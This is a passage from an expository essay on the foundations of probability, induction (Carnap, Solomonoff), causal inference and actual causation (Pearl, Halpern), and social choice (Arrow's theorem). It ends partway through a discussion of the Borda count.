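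Cox's proof requires that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z) for all values. His assumptions guarantee this only for values that someone's beliefs about nested events actually take, and with finitely many outcomes there are only finitely many of those. Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, turned this gap into a counterexample with twelve outcomes in four groups:

| Group | Weights of its three outcomes |
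| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 |

Large multipliers keep the groups' weights far apart without changing the ratios within each group. Each degree of belief is a share of the weight, except that when the belief is conditional on an event that includes all of group 4, a tiny amount of weight, δ, moves from that group's first outcome to its second.

1. In group 1, the first outcome has 3/5 of the weight of the first two, which have 5/11 of the group's weight. The first outcome has 3/11 of the group's weight, so F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11.
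2. In the same way, group 2 gives F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19, and group 3 gives F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.
3. In group 4, because of the exception, F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.
4. Now combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Starting with the first two gives 3/19, but starting with the last two gives (3 − δ)/19.

No rescaling can turn these degrees of belief into probabilities, even though Halpern found a smooth F that fits them all.

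Jeff Paris had already published a correct version of Cox's theorem in 1994. It adds the assumption that beliefs about nested events come as close as we like to every triple of values between 0 and 1, which requires infinitely many outcomes. In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern acknowledged that Cox had assumed the equation for F outright, though many later accounts omit this assumption. But Cox also needed a second equation, for negation, which Halpern found hard to see as natural. Adding imaginary coin tosses to the outcomes, or requiring the same F in every situation, can rescue the theorem for finite cases. The usual statement is still false, and it fails in the finite cases that its best-known advocate, Edwin Jaynes, cared about most. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) notes that Jaynes had a policy of working only with finite sets.

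These three arguments start from bets, errors and rules for combining beliefs, and all lead to the same axioms, much as three definitions of computability led to the same functions. The agreement is less impressive here because each argument needs an extra assumption that a critic can reject. The arguments also don't determine whether Ann should believe in rain to degree 0.9 or 0.1. The axioms even allow someone who has seen a thousand sunrises to give the next one a probability of 0.01.

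### Carnap's measure

Rudolf Carnap hoped that logic could supply the missing starting probabilities. His *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) treats the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis as a logical relation between sentences. The simplest case has two individuals, a and b, and one property, F.

| Possibility | Uniform measure | Carnap's measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are F | 1/4 | 1/3 |
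| Only a is F | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Only b is F | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Neither is F | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The uniform measure makes learning impossible, though it looks fairest. The probability that a is F is 1/2 and the probability that both are F is 1/4, so the probability that b is F given that a is F is still 1/2. With more individuals, the probability that the next one is F would be 1/2 even after a thousand Fs in a row. Carnap instead gave probability 1/3 to each possible number of Fs (two, one or none), and split the 1/3 for one F equally between its two cases. Then the probability that b is F given that a is F is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

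If the first r individuals observed are all F, Carnap's measure gives the next one a probability of (r + 1)/(r + 2) of being F. This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace had applied to the sunrise. As Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) recount in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Laplace took the Earth to be 5,000 years old and put the probability that the sun would not rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. He added that anyone who knew why the sun rises would be far more confident.

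Both versions of the rule have trouble with general laws. If there are N ravens and the first r observed are black, Carnap's measure gives "all ravens are black" a probability of (r + 1)/(N + 1). This falls towards zero as N grows, so a law about infinitely many ravens has probability zero even after a million black ones have been seen. Carnap replied that in practice people only need confidence in the next few cases.

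By 1952 Carnap had also found that his measure was one of infinitely many. For a single property, if s individuals have been examined and k of them were F, each method in his "continuum" gives the next one a probability of

(k + λ/2) / (s + λ)

of being F, where λ can be any number from zero up. After 8 Fs in 10 cases, λ = 0 gives 0.8, λ = 2 gives 0.75 (Laplace's rule) and λ = 10 gives 0.65. As λ grows without limit, the answer approaches 0.5. Logic doesn't favour any of these values. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* relates, Carnap came to think that a scientist could change inductive methods as people change a saw or a car. Programmers still use the formula to estimate the frequencies of rare words, but they choose λ by seeing what works.

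### Grue and the diagonal sequence

Even with λ fixed, the results depend on which properties the language has words for. Nelson Goodman showed this with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Let a be one of these emeralds and b one that nobody will examine before 2100, and suppose for simplicity that every emerald is green or blue. If F is "green", Carnap's measure gives a probability of 2/3 that b is green. If F is "grue", the same formula and evidence give a probability of 2/3 that b is grue, which means that b is blue.

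Whether a definition is complicated or mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so neither is a good reason to reject "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before 2100, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, otherwise bleen". Carnap answered that inductive logic should use only purely qualitative properties, and that "grue" is not one. This is sensible, but the form of a word doesn't show whether it names a qualitative property. The measure therefore rests on a judgement about the world, and Carnap had wanted logic to replace such judgements.

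Hilary Putnam's objection, published in 1963, applies whatever vocabulary is chosen. Putnam set two conditions for a general method of prediction. It should eventually learn any pattern that a computer could generate, and a computer should be able to carry it out. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a short proof that no method meets both conditions. For any computable method, one can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always writing a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2.

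Suppose the method is Laplace's rule. Before any data, it gives each digit a probability of 1/2, so we write 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so we write 1. The counts are now equal again, so we write 0. Continuing this way produces 010101…, an obvious pattern, yet Laplace's rule never gives the next digit a probability above 1/2. We could add a special rule for alternating digits, but the new method would fail in the same way on a different sequence. Because the method is computable, the sequence constructed from it is also computable.

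Goodman's puzzle showed that the measure depends on the choice of language, and Putnam's proof showed that no computable measure can learn every computable pattern. Together they overturned the part of Carnap's theory that called for a single logical measure. Many philosophers went back to the view of Ramsey and de Finetti that any starting probabilities are permissible if they obey the axioms.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

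In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that meets Putnam's first condition and fails the second. Choose a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program. The prior probability of a string x of 0s and 1s is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over every program p that makes U print x.

Each program counts only up to the point where it has printed x, though it may print more afterwards. M(x) is the chance that U prints x when fed coin tosses. Short programs count for much more than long ones. Suppose U has printed ten zeros and only two programs matter: a 10-bit program that goes on printing zeros, and a 13-bit program that switches to ones. The first has eight times the weight of the second, so the next digit is 0 with probability 8/9.

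Solomonoff proved his main guarantee 14 years later, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. If a computable process generates the data, the total expected squared error of M's predictions, over the infinite future, is at most roughly the length in bits of the shortest description of that process. For example, if a 100-bit program generates a fixed sequence, M gives any opening stretch of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100), however long the stretch. That probability is the product of the probabilities M gives to each correct digit in turn, so only a limited number of them can be far below 1, and their total shortfall from 1 is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69. M also becomes certain of true general laws, whereas Carnap's measure keeps their probability at zero. But *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) proves that M does so more slowly than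 any computable rate.

Putnam's argument implies that M is not computable. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on M's predictions, but, as Sterkenburg explains, nobody can know how close any given estimate is. M also does not quite obey Kolmogorov's axioms unless it is rescaled. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of the two possible next digits can add up to less than 1.

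M also depends on the choice of U. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator. If the translator is c bits long, the probabilities that the two machines give to a string differ by a factor of at most 2^c. With enough data, their predictions almost certainly converge. But Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that on some universal machines, "zeros so far, then ones" has a shorter program than "all zeros". Nothing in the theory favours a more natural machine, so Goodman's puzzle recurs as the problem of which machine to choose.

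*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that once everyone agrees on a suitable machine, its details matter little. That is fair, but choosing a suitable machine takes the same kind of judgement as rejecting "grue". Without such an agreement, the choice of machine can make an enormous difference. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that its guarantee for trained predictors keeps the same form when the machine changes, but the part of the bound that comes from imperfect training can grow by a factor of 4^c, where c is the length in bits of the translator between the machines. For a 100-bit translator, that factor is about 10^60. Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice, because *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that averaging leads back to the same class of priors.

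Supporters reply to the first problem that we can approximate M, and to the second that all versions of M converge. Neth shows that these answers don't work together. Any computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations can differ over which sequences those are, so more data may drive them further apart. Sterkenburg adds that every computable method of prediction approximates M on some machine, so the advice to approximate M rules out almost nothing. The theorems of Solomonoff's theory still hold, and Marcus Hutter made the theory part of AIXI, his definition of an ideal agent, but it has not provided a unique starting point that anyone can use.

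### Rich languages and computable probabilities

Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs, but scientists usually state theirs in sentences, often with numbers and words like "every". Putnam wanted to assign probabilities to the sentences of a language rich enough for science, and he wanted a machine to be able to calculate them. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) proved in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that these aims conflict if the language includes arithmetic and the probabilities respect its logic.

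Suppose first that P gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, and therefore 0 to every falsehood. The truths are then exactly the sentences with probability 1, so a definition of P in arithmetic would also define arithmetical truth. Tarski's theorem rules that out, so P can't be defined in arithmetic. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir had already noted this in 1982.

We might require probability 1 only for what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove. Mercier and colleagues show that this doesn't help if we keep a common rule for "some", which says that the probability that some number is F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, …, n is F. PA can prove or refute simple statements about particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5, so these have probability 1 or 0. The rule then gives probability 1 or 0 to sentences with one "some" or "every", then to those with two, and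 so on, so every arithmetical truth has probability 1 again.

If we drop that rule too, arithmetic can define a suitable P, but no computer can calculate one:

1. Suppose a computer could calculate P to any desired accuracy.
2. Let it go through all the sentences of the language in order. For each, it picks either the sentence or its negation, so that everything picked so far has a positive probability of being true together. At least one option always works, and the computer can find it by calculating both probabilities more and more accurately until one is clearly above zero.
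3. The sentences it picks never contradict PA, because anything that does has probability zero. They also settle every question in the language.
4. The computer would therefore have a consistent and complete extension of PA. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computer can produce one.

The best remaining option is a P that a computer can approximate, but with no way to tell how close the approximation is, as with Solomonoff's predictions. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless in practice and suggest dropping the requirement that a reasoner be certain of every theorem. One weaker requirement is that anyone who has learned A and "if A then B" should be certain of B. Logical induction, an algorithm published in 2016, also relaxes the requirement, since its probabilities become consistent only in the limit.

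## Do causal models say what caused what?

Someone can know every relevant probability and still not know what would happen if they changed something. A storm is more likely when a barometer's needle falls, but pushing the needle down by hand does not make a storm more likely. Theories of causation try to explain this difference.

Causal models address two kinds of question. General causation concerns what tends to produce what, such as whether a drug cures a disease. Actual causation concerns particular events, such as whether the dose Ann took on Monday caused her recovery. Researchers now have a stable formal theory of general causation, but they have repeatedly revised their theories of actual causation.

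### The kidney-stone reversal

In 1986 British doctors published success rates for two treatments for kidney stones: open surgery (A) and a newer method that removes stones through a small puncture in the skin (B).

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

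Treatment A did better on small stones and on large ones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who discussed it in 1951. It arose here because large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of the patients who had treatment A had large stones, compared with 23% of those who had treatment B.

To compare the treatments fairly, we can estimate how often each would succeed if all 700 patients received it. Of these patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. Treatment A would succeed in about 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% = 83% of cases, and treatment B in about 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69% = 78%.

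Whether to make this adjustment depends on what causes what, which we can't tell from the numbers alone. Suppose the first two rows recorded normal and high blood pressure after treatment, instead of small and large stones. Treatment A would then leave most patients with high blood pressure, and any harm this did would be part of A's effect. Adjusting for blood pressure would hide that harm. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the overall figures would be the right ones to use, and B would be the better treatment even though the numbers in the table are the same.

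### Models and interventions

In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to state such causal assumptions exactly. A structural causal model consists of variables and an equation for each, which gives its value in terms of the variables that directly influence it. For the kidney stones, the equations are:

- Size = U₁
- Treatment = f(Size, U₂)
- Recovery = g(Size, Treatment, U₃)

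U₁, U₂ and U₃ stand for outside influences, which we assume are independent of one another. The model's graph has an arrow from size to treatment, and arrows from both to recovery.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. To represent giving everyone treatment A, written do(A), we replace the second equation with "Treatment = A". P(recovery | A) is the share of patients who recovered among those who got A, 78%. P(recovery | do(A)) is the share who would recover if everyone got A, 83%. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the second probability, and the same distinction underlies causal decision theory's account of rational choice.

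Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, has three rules for removing "do" from a formula. The graph determines when each rule applies. Roughly, they are:

1. We may drop an observation if it tells us nothing more about the outcome, given what else we know.
2. We may treat an intervention as an observation if, given what else we know, only the variable's own effects link it to the outcome.
3. We may drop an intervention if it cannot affect the outcome.

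The rules justify the adjustment for stone size:

1. By ordinary probability theory, P(recovery | do(A)) is the sum, over both sizes, of P(recovery | do(A), size) × P(size | do(A)).
2. Treatment cannot affect how large a stone was beforehand, so rule 3 turns P(size | do(A)) into P(size).
3. Among patients with stones of the same size, nothing else in the graph links the choice of treatment to recovery. Rule 2 therefore turns P(recovery | do(A), size) into P(recovery | A, size).
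4. The result contains only observed frequencies, and it is the weighted average above.

The calculus can sometimes find an effect even when nobody has measured a common cause. Suppose an unknown gene influences both smoking and cancer, but smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only through smoking. We can then calculate smoking's effect on tar directly, calculate tar's effect on cancer by adjusting for smoking, and combine the two.

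In 2006 two teams, Yimin Huang with Marco Valtorta and Ilya Shpitser with Pearl, proved that the do-calculus is complete. If its rules can't turn an effect into a formula without "do", no method can calculate that effect from the graph and the observed probabilities alone, because there are two models with the same graph and probabilities but different effects. For example, if all we know is that a hidden factor may influence both treatment and recovery, that factor could account for the whole correlation between treatment and recovery.

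These results assume that the graph is correct. It must include every hidden common cause, and it may leave out an arrow only where one thing does not directly influence another. The standard theorems also assume that there are no feedback loops, that we know the probabilities exactly, and that every relevant treatment occurs in every group of patients. Many statisticians prefer to write causal assumptions in another notation, potential outcomes, which gives each patient one outcome for each treatment. For models without feedback, each notation can be translated into the other. Pearl's theory has held up as an account of what follows from causal assumptions and data, but someone still has to supply the assumptions.

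### Can software find the graph?

A randomised experiment can show whether one variable affects another, but experiments are often expensive or impossible. Causal discovery software is therefore designed to infer the graph from data. One obstacle is that different graphs can produce the same correlations. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are correlated, but knowing A doesn't help us predict C once we know B. The same is true if the arrows all run the other way, or if B causes both A and C, so more observations of the same kind don't distinguish these three graphs.

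Software can use further assumptions to choose between such graphs. One common assumption is that an effect equals some function of its cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. If this is true, an equation in the wrong direction usually can't have the same form, so software can infer the direction from the data.

In 2016 Joris Mooij and colleagues tested this idea on 100 pairs of real measurements whose causal direction was known, such as altitude and temperature. The best method was right about 63% of the time, plus or minus 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on simulated data had looked better, partly because of a flaw in the simulations. In 2021 Alexander Reisach and colleagues showed that variables in common simulations tend to vary more the further they are down the causal chain. A program that just sorted variables by how much they varied could match leading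 methods, and those methods did much worse once the researchers put all variables on the same scale.

Experimental data hasn't reliably fixed the problem. In 2022 Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues tested causal discovery methods on measurements from cells in which biologists had switched off particular genes. Methods that used these interventions did no better than methods that ignored them, although they do better in simulations.

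Good tests are hard to build because researchers seldom know the true graph. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (2026) calls the shortage of real data with known causes a fundamental challenge. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), only one of the standard test networks has data from interventions, and it consists of 11 proteins with 17 connections. Causal Chambers, a newer project, uses laboratory devices whose workings are known and whose settings a computer can change.

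Researchers now also run these tests on large pretrained models. *FoundCause* (2026) describes a model that learns from simulated causal systems, and evaluates it on 14 real and semi-synthetic datasets and on cause-effect pairs like Mooij's. The newest benchmark, *CausalArena* (September 2026), is for discovery methods in the era of pretrained models.

### What a trial can't tell Ann

Even a correct graph and perfect trial data may not settle a question of actual causation. Suppose that in a huge randomised trial, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. Perhaps the drug does nothing. Or perhaps half the patients recover only if they take it, and the other half only if they don't. Ann took the drug and recovered. In the first case the drug had nothing to do with her recovery, and in the second she would not have recovered without it. The trial can't distinguish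 these cases, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it.

The statistician Philip Dawid concluded that there is no point in developing a theory of such questions. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), which gives axioms for reasoning about what would have happened, concedes that nobody can check the answers without further assumptions, but defends having a theory because such reasoning is a fundamental part of human thought. Courts also have to decide whether a particular act caused a particular injury. But Dawid's objection means that disputes about actual causation usually depend on people's judgements about examples, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

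### Lewis and the rock-throwers

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. To work out what would have happened, we consider the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the second event is missing. These worlds normally share our past until just before that event. If the barometer had not fallen, the air pressure would still have dropped and caused the storm, so the storm does not depend on the barometer.

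An effect may not depend on its cause, because a backup might have produced it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins. The first shoots a dictator, and the second, who would otherwise have fired, holds back. The death therefore doesn't depend on the first assassin's taking aim. Lewis solved this by defining a cause as an event connected to its effect by a chain of dependence. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin's aim, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, because by then the second assassin has given up.

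Ned Hall's example of two rock-throwers is a counterexample to this definition. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the shattering, but the bottle would have shattered without it. No chain helps, because even if Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-flight, Billy's would still have shattered the bottle.

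Lewis rejected the solution that a later shattering would have been a different event, so that the actual shattering did depend on Suzy's throw. By the same reasoning, if a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner is a cause of the death. In 2000 he proposed that one event causes another if small changes to the first would change whether, when or how the second happens. Suzy's throw then counts as a cause because small changes to it alter the shattering, unlike small changes to Billy's. Critics replied that rain in December may delay a forest fire from January to February, which alters the fire, though few people would call the rain a cause of it.

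Lewis also kept his rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, which creates a separate problem. Suppose a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking lets the hiker walk on. The rule implies that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on, which seems wrong.

### Three Halpern-Pearl definitions

In 2001 Pearl and Joseph Halpern, who had found the counterexample to Cox's theorem, offered a definition based on structural equations. It replaced an earlier attempt by Pearl that had run into counterexamples. For the rock-throwers, let each variable be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

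- SH = ST (Suzy's rock hits if she throws.)
- BH = BT and not SH (Billy's hits if he throws and hers doesn't hit.)
- BS = SH or BH (The bottle shatters if either rock hits.)

In each version of the definition, X is a cause of E if both actually happened, X passes a test, and no smaller part of X passes it. The last condition excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping a cigarette and sneezing. The versions differ in the test:

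| Version | The test |
| --- | --- |
| 2001 | We may set some other variables to any values. With these settings, E happens if X does, but not if X is suitably changed. E must still happen with X if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. |
| 2005 | As in 2001, but with X in place, E must also happen if we make only some of the settings. |
| 2015 | We may only hold other variables at their actual values. When we do, E does not happen if X is suitably changed. |

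A case that Mark Hopkins and Pearl published in 2003 forced the first change. Alice loads Bob's gun, but Bob doesn't shoot. Carl loads and shoots his own gun, and a prisoner dies. Under the 2001 version, we can suppose that Bob shot and Carl didn't. The prisoner would then have died only if Alice had loaded Bob's gun, so her loading it counts as a cause of the death, even though Bob never fired it. Under the 2005 version, her act counts as a cause only if the prisoner would also die when neither Carl nor Bob shoots. The prisoner would survive, so her act is no longer a cause.

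The 2005 version then faced its own counterexamples. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. The two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory. But if there is also a third candidate, who gets no votes, the definition counts them as causes. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the count would have been 9 to 2 to 8, and one of the loser's two voters could then have created a tie by switching to the third candidate too.

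Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, avoided such cases by no longer allowing imaginary settings. The rock-throwers come out as follows:

1. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so we may hold BH at 0.
2. If Suzy had not thrown, SH would be 0. Since BH stays at 0, the bottle would not shatter. Suzy's throw is a cause.
3. If Billy had not thrown, Suzy's rock would still have hit. Holding other variables at their actual values changes nothing, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

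In step 2, we imagine Billy's accurate throw missing although nothing is in its way. This is odd, but it captures the reason people give for blaming Suzy, which is that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

Under the 2015 version, if two rocks hit at the same moment, neither throw passes the test alone but the two together do, so each throw is only part of a cause. Halpern observes that these parts often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. He admits that he knows "no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the 'right' one" and can only hope to show that it is useful.

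### A dozen examples and 190,517 models

Clark Glymour and colleagues attacked the method of testing definitions by example in *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010). They counted 190,517 possible models with just three binary causes and one effect, while the literature relied on about a dozen standard examples. The number is large because three binary causes have eight combinations of values, which allow 256 rules for the effect, and the causes can also influence one another.

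Many definitions can agree about a dozen examples and disagree about thousands of other cases. Even if a definition gave the right answer in twelve models drawn at random, its error rate across all the models could plausibly be as high as 22%. Philosophers instead chose the standard examples because people have strong judgements about them, and theorists adjusted their definitions to fit.

Glymour and colleagues showed the danger with a larger example. Five ranch hands vote on whether to ride out or stay. If the first two agree, they decide. If the last four agree and the first disagrees with them, the first decides. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote to ride out and the other three vote to stay, so they all ride out. The 2001 and 2005 versions count all five votes as causes of this, including the three votes to stay. The 2015 version counts only the first vote. Halpern himself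 judges that the first two votes are the causes.

Halpern replies that the model should include variables that record which part of the rule decided the outcome. All three versions then name the first two voters. This is reasonable, since the rule that settled the vote does seem relevant. But the modeller adds these variables after seeing the wrong answer, which makes the definition hard to refute. One can also construct cases where repeatedly adding variables makes the answer alternate endlessly between yes and no.

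Defenders can also point out that many of the 190,517 models are easy. Halpern proved that all three versions agree whenever the effect would not have happened without one particular event, which is arguably the most common case. This agreement makes the definition safer in ordinary use, but it doesn't help with cases that have backups or several sufficient causes, which are why people wanted a new definition.

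### Normality and later objections

Some examples suggest that equations alone can't determine what people call a cause. In one, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but an assassin has already decided not to poison it. The person survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and here both are true. The structure is the same when two rocks hit a bottle at once and either alone would have shattered it. Most people call both throws causes of the shattering, but don't call the antidote a cause of survival. A definition that uses only the equations and the values of the variables must treat the two cases alike.

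Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock responded in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) by adding a ranking of how normal different situations are. A test for causation may then use an imaginary situation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The antidote makes a difference only in a situation where someone poisons the coffee, which is less normal than what actually happened, so the antidote does not count as a cause.

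Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer objected in 2017 that "normal" has no single clear meaning, since it can refer to what is frequent, moral or legal, and these may conflict. They argued that a better choice of variables removes many of the problem cases, and that normality affects which causes people notice but not what is a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour argued in their 2018 review of Joseph Halpern's *Actual Causality* that adding normality conditions to the basic theory makes it wrong in some cases it had gotten right, but that without them it gives implausible answers in other cases.

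Rosenberg and Glymour's main example is a gang whose members always obey their leader. The leader orders them to join in a murder, and the leader and followers all shoot the victim at once. Any one shot would have been fatal. Under the 2015 version, only the leader caused the death, because nobody would have shot if the leader had not, and a follower's shot makes no difference if we hold the leader's shot fixed. Rosenberg and Glymour called this result morally intolerable.

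Small changes to the prisoner case provide further evidence against the 2015 version. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers 2021) compares six variants, in all of which Alice loads Bob's gun and Carl shoots the prisoner. The table shows whether Alice's act counts as a cause of the death, or part of a cause, under the 2015 version and under Beckers's own definition.

| Does Bob shoot? | How Bob and Carl decide | 2015 version | Beckers |
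| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Independently | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Bob copies Carl | No | Yes |
| Yes | Carl copies Bob | Yes | Yes |
| No | Independently | No | No |
| No | Bob does the opposite of Carl | No | No |
| No | Carl does the opposite of Bob | Yes | No |

In the last row, Alice is partly responsible for the death under the 2015 version, although nobody fired the gun she loaded. If Alice had not loaded the gun and Bob had pulled the trigger, Carl would not have shot, and the prisoner would have lived. Alice's loading the gun and Bob's not shooting are therefore a joint cause of the death.

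Beckers agrees that examples alone can't produce a consensus, and starts from an older idea, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. "Necessary" and "sufficient" can be made exact in several ways, and combining these gives twelve definitions, one of which is equivalent to the 2015 version. Beckers prefers a different one, largely because it handles examples well, so Glymour's objection applies to that choice too.

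Other proposals have followed. Andreas and Guenther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, remove information about which events happened until the model no longer settles whether the effect occurs, and then require that adding the cause imply that it does. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives a more abstract definition that does not need structural equations. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) offers another definition and reports that considerable disagreement remains because different examples favour different theories. Some philosophers suspect that there are several concepts of actual causation rather than one. The Halpern-Pearl definition therefore counts as revised, and the concept of actual causation as split.

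Researchers still find the definitions useful. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the 2015 version, whose test is also easier for a computer to check than those of the earlier versions. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies all three versions to diagrams engineers use to show how failures of parts combine to make a system fail. The definitions suit these diagrams well because engineers have already agreed on the variables and how they interact.

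## Can many people's preferences be combined into one?

Disputes about actual causation arise because people disagree about examples. In collective choice the disagreement comes first: people want different things, and a theorist has to define what they want as a group. The Marquis de Condorcet found the basic difficulty in 1785. Three voters rank three options:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
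| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his successors examined voting methods one at a time. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, instead listed conditions that any good method should meet and worked out which methods meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their standard form:

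- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences the group always adopts.

Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all five conditions if there are at least three options. To prove it, we assume the first four and show that some voter is a dictator. We call a set of voters decisive if, for any options x and y, the group prefers x to y whenever everyone in the set does.

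1. Suppose that in one case the members of a set S prefer x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the group prefers x. By independence, S wins whenever opinion on x and y divides this way.
2. Take a third option z. Let S rank x first, y second and z third, and let everyone else put y first. The group prefers x to y by step 1 and y to z by unanimity, so it prefers x to z. We assumed nothing about how the others rank x and z, so S always gets its way on x over z. Repeating the argument for other pairs shows that S is decisive.
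3. By unanimity, the set of all voters is decisive. Split any decisive set of two or more people into parts S₁ and S₂. Let S₁ rank the options ABC, S₂ rank them CAB, and everyone else rank them BCA, as in Condorcet's cycle.
4. Both parts prefer A to B, so the group does too. If it also prefers A to C, then S₁ has won against everyone else and is decisive by step 2. If not, it ranks C at least level with A and therefore above B, so S₂ has won against everyone else and is decisive.
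5. Every decisive set of two or more people therefore contains a smaller one. Eventually we reach a single person, who is a dictator.

### A false theorem and its repair

The version of the theorem that Arrow published in 1951 was false. It required the method to handle every combination of rankings of some three options, but not every combination of rankings of all the options. Julian Blau found a counterexample in 1957, which Eichinger (2009) retells in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. There are four options, a, b, c and d, and at least three people, one of whom is called Glutton. Everyone ranks d either first or last, and the others always put it at the opposite end from Glutton. People may rank a, b and c in any way. The group's ranking copies Glutton's ranking of a, b and c, but puts d where the others put it. This method meets all of Arrow's original conditions. It always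 produces an ordering, and Glutton is not a dictator, because the group always overrules Glutton about d.

Blau restored the theorem by requiring the method to handle every possible combination of rankings. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted Blau's criticism but objected that the new assumption was far stronger than Arrow's. Arrow adopted it anyway in his 1963 second edition. He also replaced two older conditions with unanimity. One was that an option never falls in the group's ranking because people rank it higher, and the other was that no group preference is fixed in advance.

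### What each way out costs

One way to avoid this problem is to restrict the preferences people may have. Suppose five housemates vote on the heating, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting always yields a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. If someone proposes a warmer setting, the middle voter and everyone who wants it cooler form a majority against it. When preferences are single-peaked, the middle one of three settings is never anyone's last choice. Condorcet's voters can't fit this pattern, because each of A, B and C is somebody's last choice.

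But many choices don't fit on a line. Suppose three selfish people divide £90 by majority vote. Two of them prefer (0, 60, 30) to (45, 45, 0), two prefer (30, 0, 60) to (0, 60, 30), and two prefer (45, 45, 0) to (30, 0, 60), so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

Another way out is to allow the group's indifference to be inconsistent, so that the group can be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet prefer A to C. Allan Gibbard proved that this only replaces the dictator with an oligarchy, in which each oligarch has a veto and the group adopts any preference they all share.

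If we drop independence, we can use the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose voter 1's true ranking is ABC, voter 2's is CBA, and alphabetical order breaks ties. If both vote honestly, each candidate gets two points, so A wins. If voter 2 submits BCA instead, B wins with three points. Both voters still rank A and B in the same order as before, but the group's order of the two has changed, which violates independence. Voter 2 also gains by lying, since they prefer B to A. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his method was meant for honest people.

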